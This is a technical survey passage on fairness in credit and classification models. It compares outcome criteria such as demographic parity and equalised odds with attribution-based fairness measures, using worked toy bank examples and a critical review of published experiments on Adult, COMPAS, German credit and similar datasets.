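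With population-wide Shapley values, the bank fully satisfies matched attribution parity, because a woman and a man with the same income always receive the same explanation. EDiff is therefore zero. Exact matching would give two identical sets of attributions, so GPF_FAE would be 1.

It does not satisfy Equal Treatment. The attribution for income averages +5 among men and −5 among women, because the men earn more. So the same bank fails the unconditional form of attribution parity and passes the matched form. Under Equal Treatment, a difference in income between the groups counts as a difference in treatment. Matched parity compares only people with the same income, and it doesn't test whether the bank should be using income at all.

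### What Equal Treatment implies

Equal Treatment implies demographic parity. If a list of attributions is independent of the protected attribute, so is anything we can calculate from the list. We can calculate the score by adding the attributions to the average score, which is the same for everyone. The score is therefore independent of the protected attribute. If the bank applies the same cut-off to everyone, its decisions are also independent of the protected attribute, which is demographic parity.

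The argument also sets a minimum on how much a gap in approvals must show in the attributions. Suppose, as before, that the bank approves 40% of men and 30% of women. An inspector can work out an applicant's score and decision from the attributions, then guess "man" for approvals and "woman" for refusals. With equal numbers of men and women, this rule is right 55% of the time, so the best possible inspector must be right at least that often.

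In practice, the guarantee can fail because Mougan and colleagues leave the attribution of the protected attribute out of the data they give the inspector. This does no harm if the model does not use the protected attribute, as in their synthetic experiments. But the toy bank gives men six extra points. If men and women have the same incomes and education, the whole difference between the groups is in the attribution of sex. An inspector without that number would have an AUC of 0.5, and an auditor might conclude that demographic parity holds even though men score six points more on average.

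The converse of the theorem is false, as the income-and-education bank shows. A model can be a counterexample even if it ignores the protected attribute. In Mougan and colleagues' example, the score is the sum of two inputs. In one group the first input averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group the two inputs have swapped places. The sum has the same distribution either way, so demographic parity holds, but a given input raises the score in one group and lowers it in the other. (They subtract each group's own average when they calculate the attributions, while the standard formula subtracts the average of the whole population. The distributions differ between the groups in both cases.)

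Equal Treatment also implies less than its name suggests. Consider a bank that scores men by their income and women by *minus* their income:

$$f = \begin{cases} i & \text{for a man} \\ -i & \text{for a woman} \end{cases}$$

Income is again standard normal in both groups, and half the applicants are men. If we know only an applicant's income or only their sex, the expected score is 0, so income and sex each get half the credit for the score. That is $i/2$ each for a man with income $i$ and $-i/2$ each for a woman with the same income. Since $i$ and $-i$ have the same distribution, the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, and Equal Treatment holds exactly. Demographic parity also holds because the bank approves half of each group at a cut-off of 0.

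Suppose, however, that the applicants who would repay are those with above-average incomes. The bank then approves exactly the men who would repay and exactly the women who would default. This violates equalised odds about as badly as possible, and changing an applicant's sex reverses nearly every decision.

GPF_FAE has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues define group procedural fairness by comparing similar people with each other, but after pairing them, they compare the two sets of attributions as wholes. In this bank, a man and a woman with the same income always receive opposite attributions, but these cancel out across the sets, and with enough pairs the maximum mean discrepancy approaches zero. EDiff compares each person with their own copy, so nothing cancels, and its value is about 1.6. The average distance between matched people, which Wang and colleagues use in training, would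 be just as large. It measures the property they set out to define better than GPF_FAE does.

### EDiff and the attribute flip test

If EDiff is zero, flipping the protected attribute changes none of the attributions of the people in the data. Their scores cannot change either, because each score is the sum of its attributions plus the same constant. More generally, the differences in attributions must at least add up to the difference in scores:

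$$\sum_j \bigl|\phi_j(x,a) - \phi_j(x,b)\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|f(x,a) - f(x,b)\bigr|$$

EDiff is therefore never smaller than the average change in score under a flip. For the income-and-education bank, the average change is about 1.13 and EDiff is about 1.36. The difference comes from applicants whose income and education pull in the same direction, like the pair at $i = e = 1$, because their differences in attributions partly or wholly cancel in the score. The inequality relies on exact Shapley values, since estimates may not add up to the score.

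Whether a model that passes the flip test must have an EDiff of zero depends on whether we compute population-wide Shapley values, which researchers call *interventional*, or *conditional* ones. With $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown inputs, the two versions of $v(S)$ are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

As Sarpong and Commey note, the two kinds coincide only when the inputs are independent of one another. The inputs are independent in the income-and-education bank and the minus-income bank, so the results for those banks hold for both kinds. The proof about Equal Treatment also works for both, because both add up to the score minus the average.

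The converse holds for interventional values. Suppose a score ignores sex on every combination of the other inputs. Then adding sex to $S$ never changes $v_{\text{int}}(S)$, so the attribution of sex is zero. The calculation of the other attributions doesn't depend on sex either, so they are the same for a man and a woman whose other inputs match, and EDiff is zero.

The condition "on every combination" matters. If every applicant's income equals their education ($i = e$), the income-and-education bank gives each applicant the same score whatever their sex, and an auditor who flipped the sex in real applicants' records would find no change. But interventional values still mix one person's income with another's education, so the attributions are still 0.75 and 0.25 for men and the reverse for women. EDiff would detect a difference in the formula that affects no actual applicant.

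The converse fails for conditional values. In the earlier example of the bank that scores people on income alone, a woman who earns £45,000 had conditional values of +12.5 for income and −2.5 for sex. A man with the same income has +7.5 and +2.5, because knowing that he is a man already raises his expected income to £40,000. Both score 45, but their income attributions differ by 5, and so do their sex attributions. EDiff is 10 for every applicant, which equals the gap between men's and women's average incomes in thousands of pounds, so it measures a difference among the applicants rather than anything about how the bank scores them.

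Researchers disagree about whether crediting unused inputs is a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, treat it as one because it violates what they call the Dummy axiom, under which an input that never changes a model's output should have an attribution of zero. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) replies that there is no contradiction, because the original axioms apply to the function $v$ and not to the model. This defends the mathematics, but auditors usually want to know about the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how crediting unused inputs could help reveal a proxy. The example is redlining, where lenders refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods and so excluded people by race without asking about it.

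Interventional values also have a problem, because they rely on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Suppose a bank's formula gives ten extra points to any man who is recorded as pregnant, and half of the population are men. No real applicant receives these points. But to explain a pregnant woman's score, the interventional method calculates her expected score when only her pregnancy is known. It draws her sex from the whole population, which gives her an even chance of being a man and raises her expected score by 5. Her explanation then shows +2.5 for pregnancy and −2.5 for sex, while conditional values would give zero for both. A flip test has the same problem, since flipping her sex creates a pregnant man.

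In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on whether we want to describe the model or the correlations in the data. By that standard, EDiff should use interventional values, because it is meant to isolate how the model uses the protected attribute. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also recommends interventional values for loan applicants who want to know what would directly improve their chances. An auditor looking for proxies has more reason to compute conditional values, but a nonzero conditional value for sex doesn't prove that the model uses sex.

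It is unclear which kind the published EDiff figures use. Germino and colleagues estimate attributions with FastSHAP, a neural network trained to produce approximate Shapley values quickly. Popoola and Sheppard describe FastSHAP as approximating conditional values. However, the training formula that Germino and colleagues print uses the model's output when every input is zero as its reference point. This suggests that they replace unknown inputs with zeros, which is a third option. A model that ignores sex would again have an EDiff of zero under this option.

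### Which pairs of criteria are logically independent

The table compares each measure of attribution parity with three outcome tests. It assumes exact Shapley values, a single cut-off and unlimited data. For GPF_FAE, it also assumes interventional values and pairs that are identical except in the protected attribute. A model passes the flip test if changing only the protected attribute never changes the score, whatever the other inputs are.

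| | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Attribute flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal Treatment** | Implies it, but not the reverse | Independent | Independent |
| **GPF_FAE finds no difference** | Independent | Independent | Follows from passing, but not the reverse |
| **EDiff = 0, interventional** | Independent | Independent | Equivalent, if EDiff covers every combination |
| **EDiff = 0, conditional** | Independent | Independent | Implies passing on the combinations covered, but not the reverse |

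The income-and-education bank meets both group criteria and fails every explanation criterion. The income-only bank covers most of the opposite cases, in which a model meets an explanation criterion but fails a group criterion. It fails demographic parity. If repayment is unrelated to income, it also fails equalised odds, because it approves 69% of the men who would repay and 31% of the women who would. The minus-income bank gets a different result on Equal Treatment than on equalised odds and the flip test.

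The income-only bank's conditional EDiff is not zero, so conditional EDiff needs a different example. Suppose men and women have the same average income, but the standard deviation of men's incomes is twice that of women's. Learning an applicant's sex then doesn't change the expected score, so conditional EDiff is zero. If the bank lends only to people whose income is at least one female standard deviation above the average, it approves 31% of men and 16% of women.

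Calibration is also independent of all the explanation criteria. The income-and-education bank is calibrated but fails all of them. Conversely, a bank can give both groups the same scores for the same reasons and still not be calibrated, if women repay more often than men with the same score.

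## Giving both groups the same reasons: experiments

We built the banks in the last section by hand, so they show what can happen but not what usually happens. What a trained network does depends on its data and training. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues separately varied whether the training data were biased and whether the network gave similar people from two groups similar attributions.

### Biased data and unequal reasons

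Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on seven datasets. Six contain real records: Adult and KDD (US census records, used to predict income), Bank (who will open a deposit), COMPAS (which defendants will reoffend), Default (who will miss a credit-card payment) and LSAT (which law students will pass the bar exam). The seventh is synthetic. They considered a dataset biased if the true results differed between the groups by more than ten percentage points. Bank, Default and KDD did not meet this threshold, so they resampled those datasets until they did.

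To equalise a network's reasons, they added a training penalty for the average distance between the attributions of matched people. To make the reasons unequal, they rewarded that distance instead. They debiased the real data by re-encoding each record to hide the person's group. A network that cannot distinguish the groups cannot use different reasons for them, so to combine debiased data with unequal reasons, they restored the real protected attribute in one version and added a coin flip, treated as a protected attribute, in the other.

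The table gives the demographic-parity gaps in percentage points. In cells with two figures, the first is for the real attribute and the second is for the coin flip.

| Dataset | Debiased data, equal reasons | Biased data, equal reasons | Debiased data, unequal reasons | Biased data, unequal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 | 5.5 | 36.0 / 37.5 | 17.8 |
| Bank | 0.3 | 6.9 | 45.0 / 28.4 | 20.3 |
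| COMPAS | 5.3 | 26.1 | 31.9 / 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Default | 0.7 | 5.8 | 20.4 / 46.6 | 14.6 |
| KDD | 0.6 | 2.6 | 24.9 / 20.6 | 17.0 |
| LSAT | 0.2 | 0.4 | 43.9 / 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Synthetic | 1.2 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 34.2 |

GPF_FAE, the p-value for a difference in attributions between the two groups, was at least 0.88 for every network with the same reasons for both groups and below 0.05 for every network with different reasons.

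The networks trained on COMPAS and the synthetic data are like the bank that lends on income alone. The COMPAS network has a GPF_FAE of 0.982, which is about as equal as reasons get on this measure, but its parity gap is 26.1 points. An ordinary COMPAS network had a gap of 23.9 points, so equalising the reasons did not make outcomes more equal and may have made them slightly less equal. The synthetic data show why this can happen. The true result is positive for about 65% of one group and 35% of the other, and two of the inputs depend on the true result but have no other link to the group. Any network that uses those inputs well will reproduce much of the 30-point difference. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the link between group and result in 50 small steps, the parity gap rose and fell with it, although the networks' reasons stayed equal.

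On most of the other datasets, equalizing the reasons brought outcomes much closer together. With a moderate penalty on all seven, the average parity gap fell from 19.1 to 12.2 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. LSAT appears to have improved the most, with a gap of 20.1 points for an ordinary network and 0.4 under a heavier penalty, but this may come partly from predicting a pass for nearly everyone, which closes any gap. About eight law students in the data passed for every one who failed, so a network that predicts a pass for everyone is right 89% of the time. The LSAT network was right 89.5% of the time under the moderate penalty.

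The coin-flip networks are the best evidence that reasons affect outcomes. The coin flip was unrelated to anything else in the data, but rewarding a network for using different reasons for heads and tails produced parity gaps of 21 to 47 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's process influences its outcomes more than bias in the data does. This conclusion is harder to accept, because they chose how strongly to reward unequal reasons, and a stronger reward could presumably have produced a larger gap. They rewarded unequal reasons five times as strongly for the coin flip as for the real attribute.

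No network in the table has both unequal reasons and a parity gap below ten points. The debiased data has no disparity between the groups for unequal treatment to cancel. In the biased data, training for accuracy pushes the network to favour the group that already does better, so something other than accuracy would have to push it the other way.

### Compensation

Wang and colleagues used three standard methods to train networks for demographic parity on the same seven biased datasets. One penalises the parity gap, one imposes a limit on it, and one trains the network against an adversary that predicts each person's group from the network's predictions. All three reduced the gap substantially, but GPF_FAE was near zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where an ordinary network's reasons had been fairly equal (GPF_FAE of 0.619 and 0.422), the three methods made them unequal. Judging by the attributions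 of the protected attribute, ordinary networks either favoured the advantaged group or had no clear preference, while the networks trained for parity favoured the disadvantaged group.

A small case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose income, in standardised units, averages 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A bank uses

$$f = 2 \times \text{income} + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for group A} \\ 2 & \text{for group B} \end{cases}$$

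Scores then average 1 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2. If incomes are normally distributed, the two groups have identical score distributions, and demographic parity holds at every cut-off. But a person with an income of 0 scores 0 in one group and 2 in the other. The bonus can offset the difference in average income only by treating people with the same income differently.

Now suppose the bonus varies and the bank always approves half of all applicants, with equal numbers in each group. EDiff, the average difference in attributions when we flip a person's group, equals the size of the bonus.

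| Points added for group B | EDiff | Parity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 55 |
| 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |

An ordinary network that favours the advantaged group starts in the top row. Moving to the second row improves both measures, so it hardly matters which one the training targets. After that the measures conflict, because closing the remaining gap requires a bonus for the disadvantaged group. COMPAS and LSAT started close to the second row, which would explain why training for parity made fairly equal reasons unequal only on those two datasets. Whether it is unfair to favour a disadvantaged group in this way is a separate question.

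Wang and colleagues prefer to reach equal outcomes by debiasing the data first and then training a network with equal reasons. By their figures, this works very well, but it may only move the compensation to an earlier step. Suppose we debias the incomes in the small case by subtracting each group's own average, and the bank then scores everyone as 2 × adjusted income + 1. A member of group A with an income of 0 has an adjusted income of −0.5 and scores 0. A member of group B with the same income has an adjusted income of 0.5 and scores 2. Every applicant gets the same score as before. The bank treats everyone alike if we explain the scores in terms of adjusted income, but gives group B a bonus if we explain them in terms of actual income. Their re-encoding is more complicated than subtracting an average, but any encoding that hides the group and keeps people's standing within it has to do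 something similar. An auditor who computes attributions on preprocessed data could therefore miss the compensation.

The mechanism is also specific to demographic parity. Suppose everyone in the small case with an income above 0 would repay. Without a bonus, a cut-off at 0 predicts repayment perfectly, so equalised odds holds and the reasons are equal. With the two-point bonus and a cut-off of 1, the bank approves all of group B's would-be repayers but only 72% of group A's, so compensation breaks equalised odds. Wang and colleagues write that they reached similar conclusions with equalised odds, but their published figures are for demographic parity.

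### Pressure for accuracy

If the conflict comes from the training objective, an obvious response is to put both kinds of fairness into it. Germino and colleagues train a network on the sum of three losses with equal weights. One rewards a high F1 score (a combined measure of how many positive predictions are right and how many true positives the model finds), one penalises the demographic-parity gap and one penalises EDiff. They compared nine methods on nine datasets, over ten random splits of the data, and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 9 on each measure. These are average ranks for six of them:

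| Method | F1 | Parity gap | EDiff | GPF_FAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| Agarwal's constraint method | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 | 4.57 |
| Hardt's separate cut-offs | 7.75 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 5.38 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.08 | 6.43 | 7.45 | 6.77 |
| EDiff loss only | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 6.53 |
| All three losses | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.02 |

Germino and colleagues write that Agarwal's method and adversarial debiasing are effective for group fairness but do worse than a plain network on procedural fairness. This is right for Agarwal's method, at least on EDiff, but adversarial debiasing is not effective for group fairness. Its rank for parity is 6.43, barely better than the plain network's 6.59, and its rank for equalised odds is worse (6.69 against 6.09). It did badly on everything in the table, so it can't be an example of fair outcomes with unfair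 reasons. Hardt's method doesn't fit the pattern either, since it improves on the plain network in both parity and EDiff. Agarwal's method is therefore the only clear example among the existing methods.

A second comparison, of networks trained on different combinations of the three losses, is more informative. The network trained only for parity did very well on both parity (an average rank of 2.64 out of 8) and EDiff (2.23), but ranked 6.11 for F1. Germino and colleagues say it has no predictive utility. A network can reach parity by giving everyone much the same score, which leaves nothing on which the explanations could differ. Adding the F1 loss improved the F1 rank to 2.53 but worsened the EDiff rank from 2.23 to 6.11. Equal outcomes no longer come with equal reasons when the network also has to be accurate, because it then needs the inputs on which the groups differ.

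Even so, the parity loss did no harm here. The network trained for F1 and parity ranked 6.11 for EDiff, better than the 7.28 of the network trained for F1 alone. On average, these networks seem to have been in the upper part of our table of bonuses, where both measures can still improve at once. We can't tell from the ranks how large the improvements were.

Germino and colleagues compare two networks from a single run on the law-school records, with sex as the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing gives a parity gap of 0.0003 and an EDiff of 0.43, while training on all three losses gives a parity gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03. Both parity gaps are tiny, but an auditor who checked only parity would slightly prefer the adversarial network, even though its reasons differ more between men and women. In that network, being male counts against a student, which offsets the credit that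 men receive through other inputs.

The attributions don't establish Germino and colleagues' further claim that a law school using such a model would admit many more men than women with identical grades. If the model gives men more credit for grades but the sex term cancels it, a man and a woman with identical records might get the same score. EDiff limits how far their scores can differ, but only a flip test would show how far they actually do. Also, nearly nine in ten students in this dataset pass, and a network that predicts a pass for almost everyone has a tiny parity gap however much its underlying scores differ between the sexes.

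Joint training produces a compromise. The combined network has the best average rank of the nine methods on GPF_FAE, but other methods beat it on F1, parity and EDiff, the three quantities in its loss. Germino and colleagues also tried every way of weighting these three quantities, and a faster variant of their method was best for 59% of the weightings, against 17% for the runner-up. That comparison favours their method, because none of the other methods was trained to reduce EDiff.

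### Equalised odds and credit decisions

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, turn to credit and to methods that aim at equalised odds. Their measure, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), pairs each applicant with the most similar member of the other group who has the same true result. Only financial inputs such as income and debt count towards similarity, so a postcode does not. They explain both people's scores with *integrated gradients*, a feature attribution that starts from a reference point and adds up how sensitive the score is to each input on a straight path from there to the applicant. Then they scale each list of attributions to length 1 and take half the distance between the two lists:

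$$\text{CEC}(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{\text{IG}(x;b)}{\lVert \text{IG}(x;b)\rVert} - \frac{\text{IG}(\tilde{x};b)}{\lVert \text{IG}(\tilde{x};b)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $\tilde{x}$ is the match and $b$ is the reference point. A value of 0 means the inputs count in the same proportions for both people, and 1 means they count in exactly opposite ways.

Both people's incomes must be measured from the same reference point. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of an applicant who earns $60,000, in a group that averages $50,000, and a match who earns $62,000, in a group that averages $55,000. The applicant is $10,000 above their group's average, and the match is $7,000 above theirs. The match therefore appears to get less credit for a higher income, even if the model treats income identically for both. If both are measured from the $50,000 average,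 the applicant is $10,000 above it and the match is $12,000 above it.

Popoola and Sheppard compared an ordinary network with five fairness methods and with a network they trained for accuracy, equalised odds and low CEC together. On Adult, Agarwal's method cut the largest gap in error rates from 0.124 to 0.048 but raised CEC from 0.478 to 0.600. Their own network had a gap of 0.062 and a CEC of 0.083. They use the term "hidden bias" for cases where the applicant and the match receive the same decision for different reasons. On Adult, this affected 68% of people under the ordinary network, 93% under Agarwal's method and 1% under their own network.

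The general finding that training for fair outcomes leaves the reasons unequal probably holds. On the German credit records, adversarial debiasing reduced the odds gap from 0.210 to 0.135 but reduced CEC only from 0.559 to 0.556. On all four datasets tested, it left CEC within 0.01 of the ordinary network's value.

The stronger finding, that some fairness methods make reasons much less equal, is doubtful. Hardt's method changes only the cut-offs applied to an already trained network, so the attributions of the network's score should not change. Yet on the synthetic data CEC rises from 0.293 to 0.601, and the odds gap, which the method is meant to reduce, also rises, from 0.049 to 0.596. These results suggest a problem with how the comparison was set up and make the similar rise for Agarwal's method hard to trust.

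It is also unclear what CEC score a model would get if it treated both groups alike. In the synthetic data, the true results depend only on the financial inputs, and the ordinary network predicts them almost perfectly, so there is little reason to expect it to treat the groups differently. Yet its CEC is 0.293, and 39% of people count as victims of hidden bias. Much of this probably comes from comparing people who are not very alike, since close matches on ten independent inputs are hard to find. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches can raise the score of a model that treats everyone alike.

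They also report that consistent reasons brought fair outcomes with them. On the German records, a network trained for accuracy and a low CEC, with no penalty for unequal odds, had an odds gap of exactly 0, compared with 0.26 for a network trained for accuracy alone. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, from which fair outcomes follow. But the network's F1 score was 0.8235. In the German records, 70% of applicants are good risks, and a bank that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives

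$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235$$

The network had almost certainly learned to approve everybody. Its error rates are equal for the same reason that the parity-only network of Germino and colleagues did well on EDiff. The opposite test also failed. Adding the odds penalty alone raised the odds gap from 0.26 to 0.35, so we can't learn from this test how fairer outcomes affect explanations.

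### Comparing one person with two averages

Popoola and Sheppard use integrated gradients, without any matching, to explain each person's score twice. Each explanation starts from the average of one group's members who have the same true result as that person. They penalise the difference between the two explanations, and add this penalty to a loss for accuracy and a loss for outcome fairness. They call the method *group-counterfactual integrated gradients*, or GCIG.

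Contrary to what its name suggests, GCIG can show a difference between groups even when the model treats them the same. Suppose a model ignores the group and adds income to education, and an applicant has a value of 1 for both. Compared with the average repayer in group A, who has 0 for both, the applicant's attributions are 1 for income and 1 for education. Compared with the average repayer in group B, who has −1 for income and 0 for education, they are 2 and 1. These explanations still differ after scaling to length 1, but only because the reference points differ. Popoola and Sheppard warn in their credit study against confusing such a difference with a difference in treatment. A network can lower GCIG by relying less on inputs whose averages differ between the groups, so GCIG is closer to the unconditional form of attribution parity than to the matched form.

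Joint training improved this measure on all four benchmark datasets. On Adult, GCIG fell from 0.191 to 0.054, while the odds gap hardly changed (0.142 to 0.141) and F1 rose slightly. Agarwal's method cut the odds gap on Adult to 0.061 but raised GCIG to 0.245. So in these experiments, fairness in outcomes and fairness in explanations could each improve without the other.

The COMPAS results are less useful. Five of the seven methods have the same odds gap, 0.023, while their GCIG varies more than fivefold. Popoola and Sheppard take this as proof that equal error rates can hide different reasoning. But the F1 scores are about 0.97, on a task where Wang and colleagues' networks were right 68% of the time. Scores that high suggest that one of the inputs reveals the answer, in which case every method would make nearly the same predictions. In a further COMPAS experiment, a network without fairness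 penalties had a GCIG of 0.030. Adding the outcome penalty alone raised it to 0.034, and using both penalties lowered it to 0.023. But in the main comparison, the network without penalties had a GCIG of 0.193, and the discrepancy between the two baselines is much larger than the effects the experiment was meant to detect.

### Do the two measures move together?

In an early study, *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, Yang and Howe (2024) compared the average attributions of each group and found that these can differ even when a model's outcomes are fair. They also proved that, for models that predict a quantity, controlling one kind of fairness can influence the other under certain assumptions. In their experiments, training for fair outcomes tended to reduce the difference in explanations too, though it is not guaranteed to, and training for both worked better than training for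 either alone. Comparing averages is a weak test, because the bank that scores men on income and women on education has the same average attributions for both groups.

The parity gap and GPF_FAE agreed for most of the models that Wang and colleagues built for *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in a journal in February 2026. The two exceptions had a fair process but parity gaps of 18.2 points for a model trained on COMPAS and 14.0 points for one trained on Dutch, a set of census records. Wang and colleagues also tested each input's attributions separately to find the inputs responsible for unequal reasons. On Adult, the test identified sex and "relationship" every time. Relationship reveals the sex of the about 11,000 people in the data listed as "husband" or "wife". Removing such inputs and retraining made both the reasons and the outcomes fairer. We would expect this if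 the original networks favoured the advantaged group, as in the first row of the table of bonuses.

Only Popoola and Sheppard measure the association directly. They trained seven methods on five splits of four datasets, 140 models in all, and found a correlation of 0.244 between the odds gap and GCIG, so the odds gap accounts for about 6% of the variation in GCIG. The correlation was 0.383 on the German records and 0.263 on Bank, but close to zero or slightly negative on Adult (−0.018) and COMPAS (−0.117). They calculated their p-value of 0.0037 as if the 140 models were independent, but many are the same method trained on overlapping data, so the evidence for an association is weaker than it looks.

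A low correlation does not establish independence, though. In our small case, the bonus for group B completely determines both EDiff and the parity gap, yet the correlation between those two measures is only about 0.14 when the bonus runs from −3 to +3 in whole points. Noise also lowers a correlation. On the German records, the odds gap of the ordinary network averaged 0.333 with a standard deviation of 0.125 across splits, so much of the variation in that column is chance.

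The experiments therefore do not settle whether fairness in outcomes and fairness in explanations are statistically independent. The measures seem to be weakly related overall, and the relation differs so much between datasets that an auditor could not predict one from the other on a new model. There is stronger evidence against causal independence. Rewarding unequal reasons opened large parity gaps even when group membership was random, and training for parity made the reasons unequal on COMPAS and LSAT. However, an intervention on one kind of fairness does not always affect the other, as the Adult results for GCIG show. Whether it does depends on which group the model already favours, whether the outcome criterion is parity or equalised odds, and how much accuracy the training requires.

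### One explainer and the same few datasets

Each research group uses its own measure, and most use only one explainer. Popoola and Sheppard use integrated gradients both to train their networks and to evaluate them. Germino and colleagues use FastSHAP for both, although they fit a new copy for evaluation. A network trained with one explainer may learn to produce attributions that look equal under that explainer but not under others. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by training with simple gradients, because SHAP is too slow to run at every step, and evaluating with SHAP. They still find an improvement.

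Only one study, by Germino and colleagues, applies two explanation measures to the same networks. The network trained only on EDiff ranks first of nine for EDiff but second from last for GPF_FAE, so someone who graded it on GPF_FAE would report that equalising the reasons had failed. The two measures may be sensitive to different things. A network can lower EDiff just by shrinking all its scores, while GPF_FAE is a p-value, which can stay low however small the difference is.

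The data are narrow too. All the experiments by these three groups use Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, and most also use COMPAS or the German records. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, which is not a decision about that person. The German dataset has 1,000 records, so a test set of one fifth has 200 people, and a handful of them can change an odds gap by several points. Experiments can also use different data under the same name, as with the two very different COMPAS tasks.

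Some work goes beyond these benchmarks. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examines hate-speech detection with language models and finds that input attributions can effectively identify biased predictions, so the link between reasons and outcomes extends beyond tables of personal records. Popoola and Sheppard use American mortgage applications from 2024, with race as the protected attribute. The ordinary network had an odds gap of only 0.006 but a CEC of 0.360. Training for consistency lowered CEC to 0.159 according to their results table, or to 0.26 according to their discussion. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.998, far higher than lenders normally achieve when predicting anything about applicants, so this dataset may also contain an input that reveals the decision.

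## Explanations that are less accurate for one group

So far we have compared the explanations that two groups receive, but not checked whether those explanations are accurate. Explanation quality parity requires explanations to have the same fidelity and stability for both groups. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does, and *stability* is how little the explanation changes between people with almost identical inputs.

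### Surrogates that are wrong about one group

Fidelity is easiest to measure when the explanation is a surrogate, because we can compare its decisions with the model's. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define several measures of fidelity in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The simplest is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model give the same decision. The fidelity gap is the difference in that share between groups.

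Suppose a bank's model approves half of each group. Its surrogate matches the model's decision for everyone in group A, but for every 100 people in group B, it refuses 8 whom the model approves. Its fidelity is therefore 100% for group A and 92% for group B. The surrogate approves 50% of group A and 42% of group B, so anyone who judged the model by its surrogate would see a bias that the model does not have.

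Balagopalan and colleagues prove an identity that explains this case. Let $f(x)$ be the model's decision and $E_f(x)$ the surrogate's, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The residual is $r(x) = E_f(x) - f(x)$. With bars for group averages,

$$\bar{E}_A - \bar{E}_B = (\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B) + (\bar{r}_A - \bar{r}_B)$$

The surrogate's parity gap equals the model's parity gap plus the difference between the two groups' mean residuals. In the example, the model's gap is 0 and the mean residuals are 0 and −0.08, so the surrogate's gap is 0.08. This identity follows from averaging $E_f = f + r$ within each group and subtracting one average from the other, so it holds however badly the surrogate approximates the model.

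A surrogate's wrong refusals and wrong approvals offset each other in the mean residual, but both lower its fidelity. A surrogate can therefore have a fidelity gap and still give the right parity gap, or have no fidelity gap and give the wrong parity gap. In each row below, the model approves half of each group.

| Surrogate's errors per 100 people | Fidelity, A | Fidelity, B | Surrogate's parity gap (points) |
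|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong refusals in B | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| 4 wrong refusals and 4 wrong approvals in B | 100% | 92% | 0 |
| 4 wrong approvals in A and 4 wrong refusals in B | 96% | 96% | 8 |

Even a simple scorecard can produce the opposite mismatch, where explanations are equally good for both groups but outcomes differ. Neither explanation quality parity nor demographic parity therefore implies the other. Suppose a bank adds up points for income and years in work, and explains each decision by showing the applicant the table of points. The explanation is exactly right for everyone, and it is perfectly stable because every applicant sees the same table. But if one group earns more, the bank may approve 60% of that group and 30% of the other.

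Explanations can be equally accurate for every group and still be poor. A surrogate that mispredicts the model's output for 40% of each group has no fidelity gap. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that closing a gap can make explanations worse overall, and suggest it may be better to choose the explanation method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

### Gaps in fidelity

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets: Adult, the law-school records, a set of American recidivism records, and MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records used to predict which patients will die. They explained each model with LIME, with SHAP and with two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each input). These are the average fidelity gaps between groups for LIME, in percentage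 points:

| Dataset and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law school, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The gaps are larger for neural networks, as expected, because LIME fits a straight line to a curved rule. On the law-school records, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average, so average fidelity can be high even when fidelity for one group is low.

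The Adult figure is less alarming than it looks. Balagopalan and colleagues also report a gap in mean residuals of only 0.8 points for the network and 1.9 for the logistic regression. By the identity, LIME distorted the difference between men's and women's average predictions more for the logistic regression, even though the fidelity gap was much smaller for that model.

We can also work out that men had the less accurate explanations. With two groups, the average fidelity minus the worse-served group's fidelity equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. Here that difference is 6.9 points and the gap is 20.6, so the better-served group makes up about a third of the data, as women do in Adult.

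Unequal outcomes may explain much of this gap. The models predicted a high income 16 to 17 percentage points more often for men than for women. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everyone would match the model only when the model predicted a low income, so its fidelity gap would also be 16 to 17 points. LIME's surrogates were better than that, but any surrogate that favors the more common prediction will look more accurate for the group that receives it more often.

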